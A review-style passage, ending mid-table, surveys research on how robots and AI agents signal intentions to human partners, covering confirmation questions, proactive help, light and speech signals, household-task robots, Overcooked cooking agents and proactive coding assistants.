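Suppose a hospital robot is bringing a tray of supplies to a nurse and meets her in the corridor. If it announces that it is going to room 12, she still does not know which way to step. Once they are both in the room, it no longer matters which side it passes her on, but she may need to know whether it will put the tray on the bed or the table.

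The hallway example leaves out a large part of assistance, because the robot isn't helping the person with a task. The adaptive robot does infer which side the person will take, but a wrong guess usually leads only to a sidestep. If the hospital robot has misunderstood which supplies the nurse asked for, it could pass her smoothly in the corridor and still deliver the wrong ones.

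## Robots that act on a spoken request with or without confirming it

A robot can misunderstand a request even when it hears every word correctly. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone at a desk who remarks, "It's dark in here." In the early evening, the person probably wants the lamp on, but in the early morning they probably want the robot to open the curtains. If the robot tries to save the person effort by acting without asking which they meant, and guesses wrong, the person has to notice the mistake, undo it and ask again in plainer words, which is more work than answering a question.

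### How people check that they have understood each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines *grounding* as the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and he says "yeah" before she answers "no". To ask the question, the man had to say the words and the woman had to show that she had understood them.

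People in conversation aim for only as much understanding as their purpose requires. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated back the phone number the operator gave them more than 70% of the time, because a single wrong digit would make it useless. In casual talk, an answer that fits the question is usually enough evidence of understanding. A robot's action can also provide this evidence. If it goes to the curtains, it shows how it interpreted what was said. But the person sees this only once the robot is acting, which may be too late if it is pouring something.

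Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that speakers and listeners try to minimize their joint effort. A speaker may give a rough description and let the listener ask about it if that takes less total work than finding a perfect one. *Least collaborative effort or least individual effort* argues instead that people mainly save their own effort, often by making more work for the other person.

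The dispute matters less for robots, because few people mind how hard a robot works. The relevant measure is the person's total effort, including any spent repairing mistakes. A design that saves the person from answering a question can still increase that total if repairing the robot's mistakes takes more effort than answering would have.

### Asking first or just acting

Zhang and colleagues varied whether a robot interpreted requests correctly and whether it checked its interpretation before acting. They split 32 people into four groups of eight. The robot, called Tiago, fetched objects that each person could not reach. For half of the people, it made plausible mistakes, such as taking "Can you...?" as a question about its abilities.

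Within each half, one group's robot checked before acting, for example by asking whether it should put the test tube in the middle of the table. The other group's robot replied naturally but started without checking. Everyone did a low-stakes task, stocking a grocery shelf, and a high-stakes one, preparing an injection for an imaginary critically ill patient. A second robot also gave Tiago scripted hints, because the researchers could not count on people to hint unprompted. Some of the misunderstandings that people judged were therefore between two robots.

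After each task, people used a five-point scale to rate how much effort they put into communicating. The table compares the estimated odds of a higher rating in the grocery task, calculated from the published coefficients. The baseline is a robot that acted correctly without confirming the request.

| | Just acted | Asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Robot was right | 1 | 3.3 |
| Robot was wrong | 50 | 4.4 |

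Acting without checking took people the least effort when the robot was right and by far the most when it was wrong. When the robot asked first, being wrong raised the odds of a higher effort rating by only about a third. This suggests that much of the extra effort came from people not learning of the wrong guess until the robot acted on it.

The evidence for that is weak. The test of whether asking reduced the harm of a wrong guess narrowly missed significance (p = .061). When the robot acted without asking, the harm of a wrong guess was statistically significant (p = .016), but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 1,200. The reported standard error for the effort of being asked is 0.002, which is implausibly small for 64 ratings and probably means that the software failed to estimate the uncertainty, so the paper's p-value for that effect (less than .001) is not trustworthy.

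People also rated how well they and the robot understood each other. A wrong interpretation had an odds ratio of about 46,000 for this rating. This shows that the ratings of the two groups hardly overlapped, which also prevents the model from estimating the ratio's true size. Asking first had no significant effect on the rating (p = .096).

Asking reveals the robot's guess and also gives the person a chance to say no before the robot acts. The robot that asked also described objects more precisely than the one that did not. Zhang and colleagues did not test a robot that said "opening the curtains" and went ahead without waiting for an answer, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from revealing the guess alone.

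### What people wanted when mistakes were costly

The finding that people value confirmation more when mistakes are serious comes mainly from interviews. In the grocery task, people found it tiring to confirm what seemed obvious. One wished for a "skip button", and another gave very precise instructions in advance to avoid being asked. In the medical task, people welcomed the questions even from a robot that was always right, and one person whose robot had never asked for confirmation wished that it would. Some said that hearing the robot restate a vague request helped them work out what they meant.

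Participants whose robot acted wrongly without confirming the request had to infer from its movements whether it had understood them. One became resentful and did not want the robot, Tiago, as a colleague. Another did the checking for the robot in the medical task, first asking whether it knew where the 30 grams of powder was. When the robot answered that it was the white one, the participant knew it would pick the right box.

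The ratings add little support. The estimated odds ratio for the extra effort of being asked fell only from 3.3 in the grocery task to 2.6 in the medical one, and the standard error for that change is also 0.002. Six people said the stakes did not affect their feelings because they knew it was a simulation. People were also commenting, at the researchers' request, on versions of the robot that they had only heard described. The interviews still help explain why someone might want or resent a question, but they do not show how common each view is.

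In *Exploring the Impact of Confirmation and Interaction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, Smith and Dragone (2024) showed videos of a household robot to more than 100 people. They concluded that a robot may often need to confirm its actions to earn trust, but that some people care most about speed and others about control.

### Help that nobody requested

Someone who has asked a robot for something at least knows that help may be coming, but a person who receives proactive help may not realize that anything has changed. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a commander who has to find a medical kit somewhere on a floor of closed rooms. A robot that knows the kit's location loads it into a wagon and leaves it in room E, where the robot was already taking a fire extinguisher.

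If the commander does not know this, the help can make things worse. Suppose the kit started in room B and she searches the rooms in alphabetical order. Without the robot's help, she would have found it in the second room, but instead she finds it in the fifth. The robot understood her goal and carried out its plan correctly, so the delay comes entirely from her not knowing what it did.

Kulkarni and colleagues wrote a planner that helps only if the person's task becomes cheaper and she can tell that it has. Among the plans that meet both conditions, it looks for the one with the lowest value of

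α · k + (1 − α) · C

Here k is the number of steps the robot takes before the person starts, C is the cost of what she then has to do, and α sets how much waiting matters. In one simulated search, the person's cost without help was 15. The planner cut this to 3 with a 14-step joint plan when α was 0.2, and to 5 with a shorter, 8-step plan when α was 0.8.

They then showed illustrated scenarios to people recruited online. Everyone saw the robot's behavior both with and without one extra action. In the first study, that action was showing the commander what was in the wagon. In the second, it was declaring that rooms A to D were empty. People said what they thought the robot was doing and rated how easy the task was, from 1 (very hard) to 7 (very easy).

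| | Without the extra action | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized help, first study | 6 of 31 | 25 of 31 |
| Recognized help, second study | 6 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Ease of the work, first study | 3.22 | 5.96 |
| Ease of the work, second study | 2.74 | 5.55 |
| Ease of making a plan, first study | 3.45 | 6.06 |
| Ease of making a plan, second study | 3.55 | 5.85 |

The first two rows show how many people recognized the behavior as help, not how well they worked with the robot. Nobody searched a real floor, so the ratings reflect how hard people imagined the work would be. These ratings differed by a very large amount, 1.6 to 1.95 standard deviations.

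People may have rated the search as easier because the extra action showed them where to look, not because they recognized that the robot was helping. A note on the door of room E would have made the search easier even for someone who had never heard of the robot. To isolate the effect of knowing the robot's intention, researchers would need a robot that announced it was helping without revealing the location.

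People can also recognize help without knowing what the robot has done. In the second study, the commander's goal was to find every medical kit on the floor. The robot picked up two, left one in room E and took the other away. This plan was designed to simplify her search by keeping the second kit hidden. Of the 27 people, 24 recognized this as help, although a commander who needed both kits would presumably have wanted to know about the second.

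### Lights, gestures and words

People understand some of the ways robots signal their intentions much better than others. In *Do Robots Need Body Language*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot near pedestrians. After each video, people predicted what the robot would do next, choosing from six options.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
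| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Random guessing would give about 17%, so without a signal people could barely predict what the robot would do. The scores for speech and text are high partly because the test was easy, since a robot that says "turning left" has nearly stated one of the answers. Adding a second signal to speech, text or lights did not make people more accurate, though it made them slightly more confident. Body movement tripled the share of correct answers but lowered people's average confidence from 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7.

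People may understand a robot's messages much less well in person than online. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* compared two ways for a wheeled robot to communicate: colored lights, and a small humanoid mounted on top that spoke, turned its head and gestured. The study tested both methods on 97 people online and 139 visitors to a museum in Munich. Average scores for understanding the messages fell from 65% online to 35% in the museum, and the drop was largest for the lights. Cohen and colleagues' figures are probably too optimistic as well, because they come only from videos.

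Across both settings, 77% of answers were correct when the humanoid announced a turn, but only 33% were correct when a yellow light swept along the robot's side. Car indicators inspired that light, but people did not read it the same way indoors, just as participants in Hart and colleagues' study had misread turn signals in a hallway. When a red light pulsed, 77% recognized it as an error, compared with 91% for the humanoid's version. People already associate red with trouble, so they did not have to learn what the light meant.

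The humanoid combined several signals, so most of these comparisons do not isolate speech. When the researchers removed the speech but kept the gestures in one test with a blocked path, the share of people who answered that the robot was reporting an error fell from 54% to 28%. The 54% is hard to interpret because the spoken message asked people to clear the way, so "the robot wants attention" was also a reasonable answer.

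### When talking gets in the way

In *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025), teams practiced resuscitating a manikin while a robotic cart held their supplies. In a pilot study, the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", and people rummaged through the drawers while they waited for it to finish, so the researchers shortened the message to "Drawer 1".

They then tested the cart with 84 people in teams of three or four. Participants rated it most useful when it spoke the drawer numbers and flashed its lights as medication reminders, less useful when the two signals were swapped, and least useful when it gave no signals. One likely reason is that a reminder only has to catch someone's attention, which a flash can do, while a drawer number has to identify one of six drawers. The cart was telling people what to do and where to find things, so the study is better evidence on how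 to deliver a message than on whether a robot should reveal its own plans.

Even a very short message from a robot can harm teamwork. In *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication* (Lee, Paleja and colleagues, 2023), people played table tennis on the same side as a robot arm. Either partner could return a ball that landed between them, and the person had about 0.6 seconds to decide whether to go for it. In some rounds, the robot called out "Mine" or "Got it" as soon as its cameras detected a ball that it would try to hit. Teams performed worse when it did this (p = .037), and people felt less safe (p = .009).

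Saying even one word takes much of 0.6 seconds. The call may also have persuaded people to leave the ball to a worse player, since the robot returned only 65% of the shared balls at its higher skill level and 30% at its lower one. If so, people understood the robot's intention but would have done better to ignore the call. The robot also called for balls in its own area, which people had good reason to leave to it anyway.

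Confirmations that help a newcomer can annoy an experienced user. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which a robot's detailed instructions for novices were redundant for experts and made the exchange of information less efficient. They also cite evidence that people get frustrated when a robot keeps confirming things it has already understood, and that they expect it to stop as they and the robot get to know each other. In their account of Smith and Dragone's results, a robot might at first ask before acting, later talk while it acts, and eventually act without asking.

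### When a robot should speak

Like the signal in the two-job example, a question is worth asking only if it saves more time than it takes. Let *p* be the chance that the robot has misunderstood, D the time lost to a wrong action, and Q the time taken by a question and its answer. The person has to rephrase a misunderstood request in either case, so that time cancels out. Acting at once costs p · D on average and asking costs Q, so the robot should ask when

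p > Q / D

Suppose asking a question takes 4 seconds. If opening the curtains by mistake would take 20 seconds to undo, the robot should ask first only when it is more than 20% likely to be wrong. If it might pour the wrong powder into the only test tube, and preparing another would take 400 seconds, it should ask whenever it is more than 1% likely to be wrong.

A robot can also announce what it is doing and proceed without waiting for confirmation. Suppose the announcement takes 1 second and lets the person stop a wrong action early enough to avoid three quarters of the loss. The table shows the average time lost with each choice, in seconds.

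| Loss from a wrong action | Chance of misunderstanding | Just act | Announce and act | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 2% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 20 s | 20% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 s | 70% | 14 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 400 s | 2% | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 400 s | 20% | 80 | 21 | 4 |

Announcing an action works well in a wide range of cases when mistakes do little harm, but only if the person can interrupt. If the robot puts the powder in the tube before the person can react, announcing is no better than just acting.

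The formula also explains why experienced users get annoyed by the questions. A robot that is right 95% of the time makes one mistake in 20 requests on average. Asking every time takes 80 seconds in total, and catching the one mistake saves 20 seconds with the curtains or 400 with the test tube. People may also start to answer "yes" without listening. If they catch only half of the mistakes, the robot has to be twice as likely to be wrong before asking is worthwhile.

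Questions also vary in how much they burden the person. Interrupting a phone call to ask about the curtains might take 30 seconds of the person's time, which no amount of doubt about the curtains would justify. In the medical task, people wanted the robot to ask, but some also wanted it to ask faster, since mistakes and time spent on questions both mattered more during the countdown.

Zhang and colleagues recommend confirming high-stakes actions however confident the robot is, but the formula supports this only if the loss is large enough. At a 0.5% chance of error, a 4-second question about the test tube saves only 2 seconds on average. If a mistake could kill a patient, even a tiny chance of error would justify asking.

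All of this assumes that the robot knows how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance when the true chance is 20%. With the curtains, it will just act and lose an average of 4 seconds, when it could have lost only 2. With the test tube, it will announce and act, losing an average of 21 seconds instead of 4. A badly overconfident robot will therefore skip the questions that matter most, so a rule that makes it ask before certain actions may be safer than relying on its own estimate.

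The robot also has to ask about the point it might have wrong. If it asks "Do you want more light?", the person at the desk will say yes at any time of day, and the robot may still open the curtains after sunset. Asking "Shall I open the curtains?" takes no longer and would let the person catch the mistake.

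## Household robots and cooking-game partners that slow people down

A robot that fetches one object can ask about it first, but a robot and a person tidying a whole house make dozens of small choices and cannot stop to confirm each one. If both know the task from the start, the robot has less need to guess what the person wants, and each mainly needs to know which job the other will do next.

In *PARTNR*, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) at Meta tested how well people and robots share household tasks. They had 129 people do tasks in simulated homes, using a keyboard and mouse. One task was to put the toys in a toy box and then set the plants next to each other on a shelf. Some tasks also required washing or filling things, which only the human character could do.

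People worked alone, with a robot controlled by another person, or with a robot controlled by one of two Llama 3.1 language models. The "prompted" robot used a large model that followed written instructions. The "fine-tuned" robot used a model about a ninth of the size, which the researchers trained on the large model's successful runs. The table shows the results for 1,000 tasks and a second, harder set of 1,000. A step is one tick of the simulator's clock, and a wasted action is one that did not advance the task.

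| Who did the task | Steps | Jobs done by the robot | Wasted actions | Steps, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3,047 | none | 9% | 3,938 |
| Two people | 2,370 | 59% | 15% | 2,668 |
| Person and prompted robot | 4,268 | 16% | 12% | 4,080 |
| Person and fine-tuned robot | 3,443 | 26% | 13% | 3,403 |

On the first set of tasks, people were slower with either robot than alone, although they completed over 90% of the tasks in every arrangement. A person controlling the robot did more than half of the tasks, so the robot's body was not the problem.

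Chang and colleagues write that the robots slowed people down again on the harder tasks, but in their results, teams with the fine-tuned robot needed 14% fewer steps than a person alone. With the prompted robot, the difference was within the margin of error. A robot that does a quarter of the jobs may save more time on longer tasks, while the trouble of working around it may stay about the same.

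People had up to three tries at each task, and the researchers kept the successful try, or the best one if none succeeded. The figures therefore show how practiced people perform on a good attempt.

### Where the extra steps went

Human-robot teams wasted a smaller share of their actions than human pairs on the first set, and about the same share on the harder one. This suggests that the slowdown did not come mainly from people repeating the robot's work because they could not tell what it would do next. However, the robot did only 16% of the jobs, so there were few chances for duplication. The measure also leaves out waiting, such as when someone stands still for 10 seconds to see whether the robot is going for the last cup.

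People working with the prompted robot still did 84% of the jobs. By a rough estimate, a person working alone would take about 2,560 steps to do that many, but the teams took 4,268. Wasted actions rose only from 9% to 12%, so they cannot account for most of the roughly 1,700 extra steps.

Much of the loss seems to have come late in the task, after the first object was picked up. Chang and colleagues also report how many steps passed before that first pick-up. Subtracting this from the total leaves about 590 steps for a person alone, 610 for two people, 1,280 with the fine-tuned robot and 1,640 with the prompted one. Teams with the fine-tuned robot picked up their first object sooner than people working alone. This breakdown is only a rough guide, because the reported first pick-up is surprisingly late, about four fifths of the way through a solo task.

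A delay near the end of the task could come from hidden intentions. When one cup is left, the person has to know whether the robot is about to get it. A small window showed people the robot's view, so they could see what it was doing but not where it would go next or which jobs it treated as unfinished.

The robot's slow planning could cause the same delay. In automated runs, the prompted model took 4.55 seconds to plan each action and averaged 15 planning steps per task, while the fine-tuned model took 0.53 seconds and averaged 13. At those rates, the prompted robot would spend about 70 seconds per task planning and the fine-tuned robot about 7. People's tasks lasted three to five minutes on average, so the extra minute corresponds to roughly 700 to 1,100 steps, a range that includes the actual gap of 825 steps between the two robots.

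Slow planning could therefore explain the whole difference between the robots. However, the prompted model ran on more processors in the trials with people, so it was probably somewhat faster there. Chang and colleagues also conclude that a model's speed matters more than its success rate when it works with real people. On the harder tasks, the fine-tuned model did worse than the prompted one in automated runs but better with people.

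The robot's slowness alone does not explain why people did worse than they would have done alone. A person who ignored a slow robot should finish in about the usual time, unless the robot was in the way or the task could not end without it. In the automated runs, a task ended only when both agents declared that they were done or reached a limit. Chang and colleagues do not say whether this rule also applied to people. If it did, someone who had put away the last toy might have had to wait for the robot to detect that nothing was left to do. Chang and colleagues report no measure of waiting, so their results cannot separate the delay from people wondering what the robot would do from the delay from waiting for a robot whose next move was obvious.

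### One planner or two

PARTNR's best evidence that hidden intentions matter comes from the automated runs, in which the large Llama model controlled both the robot and a simulated human. In some runs, each had its own planner, and neither planner had access to the other's intentions. In others, a single planner chose actions for both. The table shows the average number of steps.

| | Two planners | One planner for both | One agent alone |
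|---|---|---|---|
| Agents had to find the objects | 3,295 | 2,298 | 2,519 |
| Agents knew where everything was | 1,916 | 1,347 | 1,590 |

Two agents with separate planners were slower than one agent alone. When they had to search, they wasted 21% of their actions, compared with 4% when a single planner controlled both. A single planner combines what both agents have seen, but that can't be the main reason for its advantage, because separate planners needed about 42% more steps even when the agents already knew where everything was, nearly the same as the 43% when they had to search.

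A single planner, however, both reveals each agent's intentions to the other and divides the work between them. Suppose a cup and a plate are left, and both agents are nearer to the cup. If each announces "I'm getting the cup", they know each other's intentions, but one of them still has to change plans. To isolate the effect of knowing the partner's intentions, researchers would have to keep two planners and pass each one's next action to the other.

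Agents that could request a summary of what their partner was doing took 3,623 steps, more than agents without this option. But they also had to look up objects by request instead of receiving a list, so the comparison does not show whether the summaries helped.

### What newer models do with information about a partner

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues separated some of these effects in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026). They ran 1,000 PARTNR tasks with four language models, two of them newer than those in the original study. The same model always controlled both the robot and the simulated human, through separate planners.

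In one condition, agents in the same room could see what their partner was doing, such as "picking up an apple". In another, agents shared what they knew about object locations but not their own actions.

| Model | Wasted effort, no information | Wasted effort, partner visible | Steps, no information | Steps, partner visible | Steps, object locations shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% | 58.5% | 4,214 | 4,022 | 4,914 |
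| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% | 36.5% | 3,056 | 3,425 | 3,041 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% | 33.0% | 4,118 | 3,193 | 3,081 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 28.1% | 3,857 | 3,112 | 2,951 |

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for all four models, most of all for the two newer ones. For those two, sharing object locations saved about as many steps, even though it did not show what the partner was doing. Some of the delay therefore came from agents searching for things their partner had already found or moved. The two conditions also overlap, because agents that could see their partner also received information about the objects the partner could see at that moment.

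The researchers also tried making each agent predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. This lowered the success rate by 2 to 7 percentage points in 15 of 16 comparisons. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that an agent may leave a job undone because it wrongly expects its partner to do it. The Llama models got the partner's next type of action wrong more than half the time, even with full information about where everything was. Announcing their next actions would have removed the need to guess, but these agents had no way to do that.

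The robot did more than half of the jobs in every run, yet the simulated human usually finished last. Sharing information shortened the time the human spent working alone at the end, but part of that delay probably came from the order of the jobs, which announcements might not have fixed. Only the human could clean, fill and switch things on, and an object often has to be moved before someone can clean or fill it.

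No people took part in this study. A search found no trials in which people did household tasks with 2026 language models, though some may exist.

### Private conventions in a cooking game

Researchers have more often tested people with artificial partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup. They cannot stand in the same square, and if both try to enter one at once, neither moves. A cook who doesn't know where the other is going can therefore lose time even if both are skilled.

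Developers often train agents for such games by self-play, in which an agent practices with a copy of itself. Suppose the kitchen is a narrow ring, and the cooks score 1 if they walk round it in the same direction and 0 if they meet head-on. If the agent goes clockwise with probability *q*, and its copy chooses independently in the same way, their average score is

q² + (1 − q)²

The score is lowest, at 0.5, when *q* is 0.5, and reaches 1 when *q* is 0 or 1. Training therefore strengthens whichever direction the agent happens to favor at first. If it ends up always going clockwise, it scores 1 with its copy but 0.5 with a person who goes clockwise half the time. Its training never rewarded it for showing which way it would go or for yielding.

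Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found conventions of this kind in agents they had trained separately by the same method. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner of a ring-shaped kitchen, some agents tended to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others tended to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one. Either convention works well with a partner who shares it.

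A convention like this hides the agent's intention only until the person learns it. After watching the agent go clockwise twice, a person can probably guess what it will do the third time. If the agent still never gives way, the remaining miscoordination comes from its inflexibility.

Carroll and colleagues introduced this version of the game in 2019 and found that self-play agents did much better with each other than with people. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people than self-play agents did. McDonald and Gonzalez found the same gap between self-play and human partners in a small rerun, reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026). Two copies of their self-play agent delivered about 7.5 dishes a round, far more than one copy did with a person.

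McDonald and Gonzalez also had 23 people play 20 rounds with the agent and 18 pairs of people play 20 rounds together. The human pairs improved steadily, but the scores of people playing with the agent did not change significantly. If people's main problem had been that they could not tell what the agent intended, we would expect practice to help. The researchers suggest that people did keep learning, but that this had little effect on the score because the agent could do most of the work alone. People did change how they played, delivering a larger share of the dishes over time.

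### Onions left on the counter

A team's score does not show whether its members work together, since one cook can make soup while the other stands idle. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore counted how often one partner's action made the other's possible. In their notation, action *b* depends on the partner's earlier action *a* if

add(a) ⊆ pre(b)

Here add(a) is what action *a* makes true, and pre(b) is what must be true before action *b* can happen. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the second action depends on the first. The researchers called the handover constructive if the onion ended up in a served soup and the cooks had not just passed it back and forth.

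The final sample of 31 people played with four kinds of agent. Developers had trained all four with varied simulated partners to prepare them for unfamiliar partners. In one kitchen, a wall of counters separated the cooks, so they had to pass items to each other. In the other, each cook could make soup alone, though passing onions across the middle was quicker than walking round.

| Agent | Constructive handovers, optional | Constructive handovers, required | Openings not taken up, optional | Openings not taken up, required |
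|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 1.9 | 11.4 | 70% | 38% |
| MEP | 0.9 | 8.7 | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 1.4 | 12.1 | 81% | 41% |
| FCP | 1.0 | 7.1 | 98% | 37% |

An "opening" is an action by the person that the agent could have built on, such as putting an onion on the counter. The agents ignored most openings when cooperation was optional. Not every opening was an offer, because a person might put down an onion just to free their hands. But the agents also did badly with a scripted partner that kept passing onions across the counter. COLE and MEP managed fewer than one constructive handover per game, when full cooperation would have produced about four and seven. HSP and FCP managed none and served no soup.

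In these games, the person's intention was often visible and the agent failed to act on it. Showing the agent's plans would not have made it pick up the onion, but the person could have known not to leave one there.

Scores rose with constructive handovers when cooperation was required (r = .81), but hardly at all when it was optional (r = .19). A high score in an open kitchen may therefore mean only that the person has learned to work around the agent. Biswas and colleagues also added 0.3 times a measure of constructive handovers to the reward during training. Agents trained this way cooperated more in simulation and scored about as well as before, but the researchers did not test them with people.

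### Agents that get in the way less

Zhang and colleagues had 73 people each play one game with each of six agents, in random order, in one of two kitchens. After each game, the players rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way" from 1 to 5.

The researchers had built one of the six agents to cope with unfamiliar people and unfamiliar kitchens. They trained a group of partners by self-play in thousands of randomly generated kitchens, saving copies of each partner from early, middle and late in its training. The agent then trained with these copies, which ranged from beginners to experts. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which partly depends on what the partner does.

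Teams with this agent scored significantly higher than teams with any of the other five, even though it had never trained in either kitchen. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way. It did not display its plans, so better training can reduce interference even if an agent does not reveal them.

In simulation, the agent adjusted to its partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it put an onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to add another. With a beginner, it tended to go to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. In a cramped kitchen, it was more likely to move away from a beginner.

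The survey had no question about whether people could predict the agent's next move. The agent's movements may have been easier to predict, or it may have just kept out of the way. A cook who blocks the pot can annoy people even if they know why the cook is there, so the rating combines several causes of trouble.

Prediction helped this agent but harmed the language models in PARTNR. One likely reason is that this agent learned to predict over billions of simulated steps, while the language models predicted without any training for the task.

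### Showing the next three moves

One Overcooked experiment comes close to isolating the effect of hiding an agent's next step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, kept the agents the same and changed only what people could see of their plans. They trained a separate program to predict an agent's moves from recordings of its past games. During play, arrows and icons on the screen showed the agent's next three predicted moves.

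The researchers divided 87 people into three groups, which saw these forecasts, random forecasts or no forecasts. Everyone played in five kitchens with two agents, one trained by self-play and the other trained with varied partners. The game ran at five moves a second, so the forecast covered only about 0.6 seconds.

Real forecasts significantly improved scores in four of the five kitchens, compared with no forecasts. They helped with both agents, including the one that was already better at working with strangers. People also said they could predict the agent better. Random forecasts did not have this effect, so the benefit did not come just from the arrows on the screen. Wang and colleagues plot the average scores without giving the numbers, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

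In one recorded game, the agent was carrying soup to the serving counter and could take either of two routes. The arrows showed which one it would take, and the person kept out of its way. The self-play agent and the more cooperative agent chose different routes from the same position, so a person could not have reliably predicted the route from what seemed sensible.

The forecasts helped even though only 60% to 87% of the predicted moves were correct when the agents played with people, depending on the agent and the kitchen. In table tennis, a spoken call made teams worse when people had a similar fraction of a second to react. Arrows may work better because they take no time to say and appear where the person is already looking.

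Forecasts made no significant difference in the fifth kitchen. It was large, and one cook could fill the pots at the top while the other served the soup, so their paths hardly crossed. As in the two-job example, a person gains little from knowing the agent's next step when that step doesn't affect their own.

The arrows may also have coached the players. A beginner who sees that the agent is about to fetch an onion learns both where the agent is going and that the pot needs an onion. Random arrows do not rule this out, because they give no useful advice either. But the agent had the same skill and training with and without the forecasts, so a lack of skill cannot explain the difference in scores.

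A similar test in PARTNR would show some people the robot's next destination while keeping its model and speed the same. It would also record how long people waited and whether the last few jobs still took so long. A search found no such trial with household tasks.

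## Coding assistants that edit without showing what they are doing

A forecast of the agent's moves helped in the cooking game because two cooks cannot stand in the same square. A programmer and a coding assistant editing the same file have a similar problem because either can change a line that the other is about to use. Many assistants avoid this by waiting for the programmer to ask. A proactive assistant can start editing at any moment, and the programmer may not know that it has started or where it is editing.

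Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, tested how much this matters. They built an assistant called Codellaborator on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and compared three versions of it:

- The **prompted** version responded only to chat messages and to comments that the programmer typed in the code.
- The **proactive** version also sent messages and edited the code on its own initiative.
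- The **visible** version was equally proactive but had presence cues, which are signs on the screen of where an assistant is working and what it is doing. It had its own moving cursor, with a bubble showing a status such as "Writing code...", and its new code stayed highlighted for five seconds. People could also attach a chat thread to a particular line.

Both proactive versions assessed whether to step in when a person was inactive for 30 seconds, finished a block of code, ran the program, pasted several lines, wrote a comment or kept some text selected for 15 seconds.

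Eighteen computer science students each wrote an event scheduler, a word-guessing game and a budget tracker in Python, using a different version of the assistant for each. They had 30 minutes for each program and a set of automatic tests to pass. The researchers logged 1,004 episodes, each of which began with a message from the person or the assistant and ended when the person moved on. For the 857 episodes in which both took a turn, the researchers compared how long people spent making sense of the assistant's message or edit. People also rated each version from 1 to 7.

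| | Prompted | Proactive | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to interpret each response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Felt disrupted | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Aware of what the assistant was doing | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

Unrequested help cut interpretation time by 43% even without presence cues, and adding the cues did not significantly change that time. People could apparently make sense of the help without having seen the assistant at work. Pu and colleagues suggest that it was easier to understand because it concerned what the person was doing at the time. The unrequested messages may also have been shorter, since many only acknowledged a finished block of code and offered more help, which takes less reading than the answer to a question.

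The statistical test treated the 857 episodes as independent although they came from 18 people, so the result is less certain than its p-value of less than .001 implies. Despite the seconds saved, the time people took per program did not differ significantly between versions, and averaged 16 minutes 46 seconds.

### What the presence cues changed

Without the cues, people often did not know whether the assistant was idle, thinking or about to write. They would start typing or move to another part of the program, and then an edit would appear. One participant found the work chaotic because nothing showed which part of the code the assistant had changed. Another was disrupted six times in one task, mostly while tidying code and not expecting help.

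Eight participants said the cues made them more aware of what the assistant was doing. One participant could tell whose turn it was by watching the assistant's cursor as it wrote. A few found the moving cursor distracting, and two thought the cues took up too much of the screen.

The ratings are weaker evidence for the cues than the interviews are. Neither the fall in disruption (p = .131) nor the rise in awareness was significant, though a study of 18 people could easily miss differences of this size. If the averages are right, the cues removed about a quarter of the disruption that proactive help had added (0.83 of 3.05 points). Most of the added disruption would then have come from the interruption rather than the assistant's hidden state. The threads may account for part of that reduction, since people got them together with the cues.

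Some interruptions happened because the assistant guessed wrong about what the person wanted. It treated 30 seconds of inactivity as a sign that someone might be stuck, but people said they were often thinking and would rather ask for help themselves. It also treated comments as requests, while one participant wrote them as personal notes. About a third of all disruptions came while people were writing code they had already planned, and only 7% came during debugging, when people had often just run the program and wanted a response.

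Presence cues also show only what the assistant is doing now. A programmer who sees "Writing code..." cannot tell whether the assistant will rename one variable or rewrite the whole function. Even when the assistant clearly states its next step, the two can still miscoordinate. One participant recalled the assistant asking which of them should write an import statement. The participant said "No, I'll write it", and the assistant replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote it.

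### Two agents with a channel to talk

An assistant that can state its plans may still make edits that conflict with its partner's. *CooperBench* tested this on 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but the agents often need to change the same or related lines.

Each agent works on its own copy of the program and cannot see the other's files. It can take up to 100 actions and can message its partner at any time. Software then merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features, and pairs also worked without being able to send messages.

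| Model | One agent alone | Two agents, no messages | Two agents, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
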